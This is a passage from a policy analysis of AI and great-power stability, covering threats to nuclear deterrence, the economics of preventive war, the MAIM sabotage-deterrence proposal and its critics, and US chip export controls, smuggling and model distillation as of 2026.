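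Nuclear command networks are also much harder targets than ordinary software. The American one combines more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and radio links, and parts of it have no connection to outside networks. An intruder would need to keep its access undetected for a long time, and could test its malware only on an imperfect model of the network. Pimpale, who is generally optimistic about the attacker's chances, thinks AI is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects it to confuse or delay the system, or to make its operators doubt what they see.

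A delay of a few hours would help only an attacker that was also ready to destroy the weapons. Several states have prepared for the loss of their leaders, which makes a cyberattack less useful but also increases the danger from an accident. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain the prime minister's instructions for retaliation. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic system that passes launch authority down if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

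### New weapons and a sudden leap

AI might also help a state invent weapons that bypass nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, new devices that disable electronics, and advanced drones. They classify these as subnuclear because a victim with surviving missiles could still retaliate. Such weapons would give the leading state another way to hurt a rival's population, but the rival's missiles would still threaten the leading state's cities.

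Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene. The speed of the leap matters more than any particular invention, since nearly all the countermeasures above take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could find weaknesses faster than the United States can modify its systems. But the paper is fairly confident that, in the longer run, constant innovation will keep retaliation unacceptable to an attacker. It notes that the United States has developed, but never deployed, other means of retaliation that do not share the weaknesses of its present forces.

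A sudden improvement in the analysis of intelligence data could be especially dangerous because it would be hard for a rival to detect. Filling the ocean with sensors would give the rival years of warning. But if an AI located mobile missile launchers in images a government already had, the rival might never learn that its missiles were exposed. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to threaten a deterrent, although it would work better against missiles on trucks than against those on submarines.

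The outcome also depends on the rival's arsenal. Russia's large and varied forces would be extremely difficult to disarm, and China's smaller force somewhat less so. A state such as North Korea would probably be easier still, because it has fewer weapons and fewer places to hide them. A state that leads in AI could dominate countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally without having to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the other unless AI progress becomes much faster than it has been. No one can rule that out, and a government that might be on the losing side would not want to wait for certainty before acting.

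### Why a state that expects to decline might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so rivals should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that states bluff about their strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later. Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as the standard account of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

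In a made-up example, two states are dividing a prize worth 1 per period for ten periods. If they go to war, each side loses 0.2 and the winner takes the rest of the prize. The declining state has even odds of winning now, so attacking is worth half of 10, minus the 0.2 lost in the war, or 4.8.

Next period, the declining state's odds will fall to 0.1. A war over the remaining nine periods would then be worth only 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7, to it, and the rising state will have no reason to offer more than that. The most the rising state can credibly offer now is all of this period's prize plus 0.7 later, a total of 1.7. It would promise more to avoid a war, but the declining state knows the rising state could break that promise next period. So the declining state attacks, even though both sides would prefer an equal division that lasted.

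A limit on the rising state's power can prevent such an attack. If the declining state's odds of winning a later war are q, waiting is worth 1 + 9q − 0.2 to it. This exceeds 4.8, the value of attacking now, when q is above about 0.444. The rising state can therefore gain some ground without provoking an attack, as long as q stays above that level.

| Case | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Result |
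|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall to 0.1, war costs 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | Attack |
| Limit keeps odds at 0.45, war costs 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.85 | Peace |
| Odds fall to 0.1, war costs 5 | 0 | At least 1 | Peace |

The last row represents nuclear retaliation. At a cost of 5, attacking is worth nothing, while waiting brings at least this period's prize, so peace holds without any limit. At any cost of war below 4, the declining state in this example would still do better by attacking.

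Slowing the shift in power can also prevent war. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.05 a period, it still reaches 0.1 after eight periods, but the state never gains by attacking, because the rising state can more than compensate it for each drop at the time. A limit on compute that only delayed a rival's lead could therefore prevent a war that a sudden lead would cause, even if it left the eventual balance unchanged.

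The example treats defeat as the loss of a prize, but governments may fear the destruction of the state itself. For that case, Patell and Guest propose that a rival holds back only if the probability that the leader will exploit its advantage is no greater than the loss from preventive war divided by the loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 5 from war and 20 from domination, it attacks once it puts that probability above one in four. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the leader, the threshold rises to one in two. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making it more destructive, but a rival that fears losing its own weapons also expects to lose more by waiting.

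### How likely is a preventive attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. Advocates of the race say that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. If that is true and China knows it, China has good reason to stop the American project by force. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Secrecy is improbable because the data centres are so large, and an American victory is uncertain if rivals think they can win.

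In their account, a rival might gamble on a limited attack, which would have to come before superintelligence existed. It could use hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the American government would limit its response to avoid all-out nuclear war. A non-nuclear attack could be especially tempting because it seems less likely to bring full retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence by sabotage, relies on similar reasoning.

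This argument is conditional, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. It shows that people who believe in decisive advantage should fear preventive war, but not that governments hold that belief. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a similar weakness. It concludes that the fear of retaliation that restrains nuclear powers is missing from an AGI race, partly because it assumes that the winner will dominate its rivals so completely that they cannot strike back. If a rival's nuclear-armed submarines survived, the winner would still have reason to fear retaliation.

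Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND rate the risk of a preventive attack as low in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, after applying to AGI the variables that make preventive wars more likely. One strong reason to doubt that an attack would happen is that both leading competitors have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) draw on this work in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they write that it is hard to imagine either power going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and doubt that an attack could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

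But Rendall and colleagues think the risk could rise quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips and is already at the centre of a territorial dispute. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war, even if neither government would have started one over AI alone.

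Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might not want to stop the United States. It could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learn, and try to put the technology to better use. That would be a sensible plan for a state so close behind, but much less so if Chinese leaders came to think that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Mueller also notes that the leading state might itself attack to protect its position.

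The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but did not use its monopoly to launch a preventive attack. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders who did not want another war and doubted that the public would accept one. This is only one case, and it offers little evidence about what a frightened rival would do, but it counts against the idea that any state with a temporary advantage will feel compelled to use it.

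### Acting on a mistaken fear

A rival that believes its deterrent is about to fail has the same reason to attack whether or not the belief is true. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that the race for advanced AI makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark also sees a dilemma in RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, because telling policymakers how much AI could change prepares them for it but may also give them a reason to consider attacking.

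States are likely to misjudge a rival's AI because benchmarks are unreliable. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume as Mueller that a long period of uncertainty before AGI could be more dangerous than AGI itself, and that faster and more open development might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps is right that uncertainty encourages miscalculation, but in the example above a rapid shift in power makes attack worthwhile, so openness about progress would help more than speed.

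Governments may also mistake a company's success for a national military advantage. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts repeatedly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. China could therefore suspect the American government of planning to use a private model against it even if no such plan existed.

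A state worried about its deterrent would most likely respond by changing how its nuclear forces operate. It might build more warheads, move its launchers faster, give junior commanders authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. These steps reduce the reward for a first strike by making retaliation more certain, but they also increase the risk of accident and give leaders less time to think. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, partly because states can make retaliation more certain in these ways, and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

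Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. The Modern War Institute essay notes that a government facing decoys and false data may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but may also hesitate to strike because it cannot trust its intelligence about the enemy. This caution applies much more to a first strike on nuclear forces, where one missed submarine could destroy the attacker's cities, than to a covert attack on a data centre, which can fail without that result.

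## Can the threat of sabotage keep AI competition stable?

The threat of sabotage could slow a state's bid for AI dominance, but it is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government would have to decide from poor evidence when a rival had gone too far, and sabotage might only delay the rival while giving it a reason to retaliate. Limits on compute could provide better evidence. They could also change how exposed data centres are to attack. Strategists disagree about whether it is safer for data centres to be exposed or protected.

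### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. It argues that a state that is behind has a reason to disable a rival's project before it is finished, because the rival could use superintelligence to dominate other states or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. A leading state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back.

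Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They also want governments to make the standoff more orderly. States would respond to a threatening project by climbing an escalation ladder, which runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low on the ladder gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

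Proponents of deterrence by sabotage suggest several ways to make it more stable. Governments would explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections and chip tracking to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects against attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

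Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into steps and estimates the probability of each, with China as the state that is behind. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give the prediction about a 25 per cent chance of being right. Lowering each estimate by ten points would reduce that to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the prediction.

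### Comparison with mutual assured destruction

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD), which its name resembles, in almost every respect that matters for deterrence. MAD is the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project, then wider targets if that fails |
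| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's AI is finished |
| Trigger | Missiles in flight | A judgement about the rival's research |
| Repetition | Hardly possible after a full exchange | Possible, though the victim repairs its weaknesses |
| Victim's ability to retaliate | Assured by surviving weapons | Likely, against data centres or by other military means |
| Result if the threat fails to deter | Both sides are destroyed | Sabotage, perhaps war, and perhaps a dominant rival |

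The most important difference between mutual assured destruction (MAD) and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is timing. MAIM calls for states to act first, by sabotaging a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous, whereas under MAD neither side could gain by acting first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference but deny that it counts against MAIM. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which also act before the danger arrives. This is a closer comparison than MAD, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and both leading AI powers have them.

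Because it can be hard to attribute, covert sabotage is better suited to delaying an AI project than to deterring one. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, unlike a nuclear attack, a cyberattack may have no obvious source. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can be deterred by the risk of losing its project, whoever might destroy it. That is true of the initial threat, but they also want early acts of sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. Such a warning is not much use if the rival takes it for a technical fault or blames someone else.

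Repeated attacks could partly make up for the weakness of each one. Suppose a project needs twelve months of work, and each act of sabotage destroys three months of progress. If attacks come every four months, the project takes three years. If they come every three months, it never finishes. A nuclear deterrent has no equivalent of this steady pressure. However, the victim would learn from each attack, and the attacker might have to escalate to keep causing the same delay.

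Retaliation favours the state with more compute. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so it would have to lose 86 per cent of it before the two were level. If it then destroyed the same share of China's, the ratio would return to seven to one. A trailing state considering sabotage would have to expect its own AI programme to suffer as badly as its rival's, and it might end up no closer to parity.

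### Seeing a bid for dominance

A state can prevent a rival's breakthrough only if it sees it coming. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that visible signs are a poor guide to AI progress. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a new algorithm, model design or way of learning from less data may matter as much and cannot be photographed. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though American intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

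Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might take this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If Chinese researchers found a powerful new design, American spies might miss it until it was too late. More sensitive intelligence would make the second mistake less likely but the first more likely.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real bids for dominance would be rare. For example, governments might examine 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are real bids. If they detected 90 per cent of the real bids and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the ordinary projects, they would have 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. A government that required more proof could avoid most of these errors, but it would lose time it might need to respond.

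Research spread over many laboratories makes the problem worse, and so does deception, since each state would want to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. Arnold also notes that watching a rival closely enough to judge its progress means learning many of its secrets, and the rival can't tell whether the spies want to monitor its work or copy it. But copying would not always be destabilising. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing the leader's model serves the same purpose as sabotage, narrowing the gap without destroying anything.

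Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and would frighten states even without MAIM. They are right about the source of the fear, but a policy of attacking on suspicion turns more mistaken fears into attacks, so states need better information under MAIM than in a race without it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to help provide that information by pushing states to accept inspections.

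*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as an ordinary data centre or a target unrelated to AI, but its rival would probably regard that as blackmail.

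The speed of AI progress also limits when MAIM could work. Arnold worries about a leap that takes days, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If the leap is too fast, rivals will have no time to respond. If it is slow, they can probably keep up by copying the leader and will have little reason to attack. MAIM is most useful between these extremes, when a state can see a rival gaining a decisive lead but can't close the gap by other means.

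### Vague red lines

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and his colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. The MIRI essay argues that a model that becomes better at ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research, so a state could move towards the line without aiming for it.

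AI coding agents are already important in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of such a loop. It is hard to tell, particularly from abroad, whether AI does half of a laboratory's research or nine-tenths.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

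These examples support ambiguity about the response more than ambiguity about the facts. States can tell when a power grid has failed or an aircraft has crossed a border, even if they don't know what will follow. With AI research, a government might be unsure both what its rival has done and how to respond. Talks could reduce the uncertainty about how to respond, but only inspection or good espionage would reduce the uncertainty about what the rival has done.

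### Delay and the size of the prize

Sabotage may not stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one after an attack. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in or followed tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed progress, but he has not seen a game in which it stopped progress. These exercises reflect their designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about how a real campaign would go.

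Delay can still be enough. If a follower is six months behind, a six-month delay to the leader lets the follower catch up. But sabotage would have to achieve much more against a leader that was pulling away quickly, which is the case that worries MAIM's supporters.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that stops its project under threat loses the project, just as it would if its rival attacked. Unless stopping brings some benefit, the state may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

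Whether any stable standoff exists therefore depends on how the rewards compare. Suppose a state values a peace in which both sides hold back at 20 and sole possession of superintelligence at 100, and would lose 10 if sabotage wrecked its project. If p is the probability that sabotage works, racing is worth:

100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

The state holds back only if this is less than 20, so p must be above about 0.73. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, sabotage must work 97 per cent of the time. If the prize were unlimited, racing would be the better choice unless it were certain to fail.

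| Value of winning | Loss if sabotage works | Value of mutual restraint | Success rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 50% |

In the third row, punishment extends far beyond the AI project, for example to attacks on the wider economy. This makes deterrence much easier but moves MAIM towards general war. In the fourth row, the result is nearly the same, but it comes from making restraint more valuable, for example through an agreement that limits both sides and shares some benefits. A mutual limit on compute could therefore do more for deterrence than better sabotage.

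Fear of losing control would have a similar effect. If the winner had only an even chance of controlling its superintelligence, and losing control had a value of −1,000, the expected value of winning would fall from 1,000 to zero. The state would then have no reason to race, even without a threat of sabotage. But leaders who ignore the risk of losing control would be the hardest to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Such a state would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose less alarming methods to avoid attack. If it refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would at least know that it was determined to race. These are real benefits, but the last would come at a very dangerous moment, because the rivals would then have to choose between a larger attack and accepting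 defeat.

### Escalation to nuclear war

Milder forms of sabotage may be too weak to stop a project, and more severe ones may be too dangerous to use. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack would be feasible, but it might leave most of the rival's programme running and still provoke retaliation.

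Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American position as evidence that vague threats deter. If they are right, the American threat should also deter China from sabotaging American data centres by cyberattack, which would make MAIM harder to carry out.

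Rehman and his colleagues worry most about the long period before any attack. Each side would search the other's research for signs of danger, knowing that its rival was doing the same and might strike first. The likely result, they write, is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". States would also have a reason to hurry, because one that finishes before its rivals respond may be able to block their attack.

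Hendrycks and Khoja deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but both the attacker and its victim would have to accept the new ones. A leading state that regards its data centres as ordinary business property will see an attack on them as the start of a war, even if the attacker calls it self-defence.

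They also concede that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. Their example is Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and little prospect of competing in AI. The state with the strongest motive to sabotage the leader could be a third country, although MAIM is usually discussed as a standoff between the United States and China. An agreement between the two front-runners would not remove that motive, and might strengthen it if the agreement secured their lead over everyone else.

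### Compute limits and exposed data centres

A limit on compute could let states rely more on measurement and less on judgements about research. The MIRI essay recommends drawing the red lines earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, rather than at automated research. For instance, two states could each agree not to assemble more than a certain number of chips for training without inspection. They could still dispute whether a violation had occurred, but it would involve physical chips and buildings.

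An early red line would also give states more time. An intelligence recursion might last only weeks, whereas a large data centre takes much longer to build. A state that noticed the construction could protest and negotiate before considering sabotage. However, an early red line also covers a lot of harmless work. Abecassis accepts that his version would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, because it is meant to stop anyone from developing such systems at all.

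This advantage would shrink over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years. A fixed limit would not cover a project that small, and the building that housed it would not stand out. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that, for this reason, a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can build a more verifiable system.

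A badly designed compute limit could make sabotage harder without making anyone feel safer. If it applied to the size of each data centre, a state could spread its chips over many smaller sites. Fear of attack would also encourage states to disperse their chips and to house them in underground or heavily defended buildings. Rivals would then find it harder to check compliance and to act on a violation. The commenter who defends MAIM suggests that states might agree to concentrate their compute and leave it unprotected, which would keep it visible but also make it easier for an enemy to target.

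Researchers at RAND recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while hiding, dispersing and hardening the infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or restrict it.

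Both camps draw on the Cold War. Supporters of MAIM compare data centres to undefended cities, whose vulnerability discourages each side from seeking dominance. The RAND researchers see them as more like missile submarines, which are best kept safe from attack.

The better comparison depends on how quickly AI progresses. If a project could produce a decisive advantage within months, protecting it would alarm rivals as a missile shield does. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, an attack could achieve little and protection would mainly prevent panic. The evidence so far favours gradual progress, since the leading American and Chinese models have stayed within months of each other. A limit on total compute might reduce the conflict between these views, because a protected data centre is less threatening if everyone knows the state has only a modest number of chips.

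### Conditions in late 2026

Data centres have proved as easy to hit as Hendrycks and his colleagues said. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. The strikes took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments across the region. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

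The strikes weaken the objection that attacking a data centre is unthinkable, but they provide much less evidence about whether MAIM would work. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain site was targeted because it supported enemy military and intelligence work, which is different from trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The attacks also came during a war already under way, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The strikes do not show that China would attack a data centre in the United States in peacetime, or that the United States would not retaliate if it did.

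The shared beliefs that MAIM requires are mostly missing. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the threat works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government seemed to think this way. In his account, American officials assumed they could stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and his colleagues also found in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. President Trump has said publicly that whoever wins AI wins. That claim is closer to MAIM's premise, but it is more a reason to race than a sign that he expects sabotage.

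AI projects are physically vulnerable to sabotage, but agreed red lines and inspections are still only proposals. If one side's AI began to pull ahead, the two governments would have to work out the rules during a crisis.

Data centres may not stay vulnerable either. After the Gulf strikes, Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. Companies have good reason to protect buildings worth billions of dollars, and are unlikely to leave them exposed for the sake of strategic stability unless a government requires it.

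## What happens when one state restricts another's compute?

Since 2022, the United States has limited China's compute by blocking sales to it of the most advanced AI chips. These export controls are the only large case of one AI rival enforcing a compute limit on another. They have left Chinese developers short of chips, though smuggling, foreign data centres and copied American models have compensated for part of the shortage. The controls have also given the Chinese government a reason to distrust compute limits of any kind.

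### The American rules

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted those too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

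In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip yet approved. The resulting rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. For each type of chip, exporters can send China at most half as many as they have shipped to American customers. An American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The cap is a ratio, like the one in the 1922 naval agreements, but the United States set it alone. The rule doesn't ease limits on the newest chips, so the ratio of total computing power would favour the United States much more than the cap does.

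Chinese companies could still use American chips outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese-owned firms need a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, after an enforcement gap that may have lasted 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, also restricts renting by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because officials think chips leak from those countries to China.

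"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance at one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, equates this with about 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s could repeat the estimated training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in about five months. The threshold therefore allows a modest training run but rules out a fast one, or one at the scale of the leading American models.

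### How many chips China has obtained

Chinese companies have bought chips legally, smuggled them, rented them abroad and used Chinese-made ones. The estimates for these channels differ greatly in quality.

| Channel | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| H20s bought legally, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 H100-equivalents | Converted from the value of imports |
| Smuggled in 2024 (CNAS) | 140,000 chips (range 20,000–800,000) | News reports and marketplace listings |
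| Smuggled through 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000–1.3 million) | Projected from the CNAS figure |
| Smuggled through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000–1.6 million) | Alleged cases combined with a model of the resale market |
| Rented abroad, end of 2025 | At most 9 million H100-equivalents | All AI chips available to rent worldwide |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | About 4 per cent of Nvidia's output | Comparison of the two companies' product plans |

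Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first method began with the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of this total. Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of 530,000. Nobody knows the true detection rate, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, and gave 700,000.

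The three smuggling estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for restricted chips and used the sellers' stated stocks as one of its sources. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS result, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS approach for its model of the resale market. Trade records are a better check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap for this one country would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the low estimate for all smuggling.

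The controls made smuggling attractive. China paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, whereas the Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Even if dealers doubled that price, smuggled chips provided more than twice as much arithmetic per dollar. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because the chip was better suited to running models than to training them.

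Renting is the least understood channel. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* bases its lower bound on journalists' reports of particular deals, and its upper bound is more than four times the compute China probably has at home. But renting is clearly important to some companies. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres.

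### The cost to Chinese developers

The shortage affects customers as well as researchers. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to Shen (2026), *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

The rule on renting could do more damage. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Suppose each new model arrives two months behind the American leaders, then falls another month behind each month until the next release. The gap would average five months with a release every six months, and eight months with a release every year. The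 controls could therefore add about three months to the average gap, and more if the shortage also made each model worse.

These forecasts come from unnamed people speaking a week after the rule took effect. 陳 adds that Moonshot has already rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has released a 750-billion-parameter model that it claims can match models three or four times as large.

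It is hard to tell how far behind China would be without the controls. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers would have matched or overtaken American ones, and notes that Chinese executives name compute as their main constraint. Those executives have little reason to make American policy look effective, so the constraint is probably real. But Chinese models are only three to eight months behind, so four years of controls have at most kept China from catching up, and have not given America a commanding lead.

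### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it a very large number of questions, often through fake accounts, and trains on the answers. Export controls do little to stop this, because the chips that produce the answers are in the rival's data centres. The copying company still needs chips for its own training, but it can avoid many failed experiments and much of the data preparation.

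In September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic reported the same month that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models appeared to come from distillation campaigns. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 400 billion, or 4 per cent of a training run of 10 trillion tokens. That is too little text to replace ordinary training, so its value would lie in the quality of the answers, especially worked solutions to hard problems.

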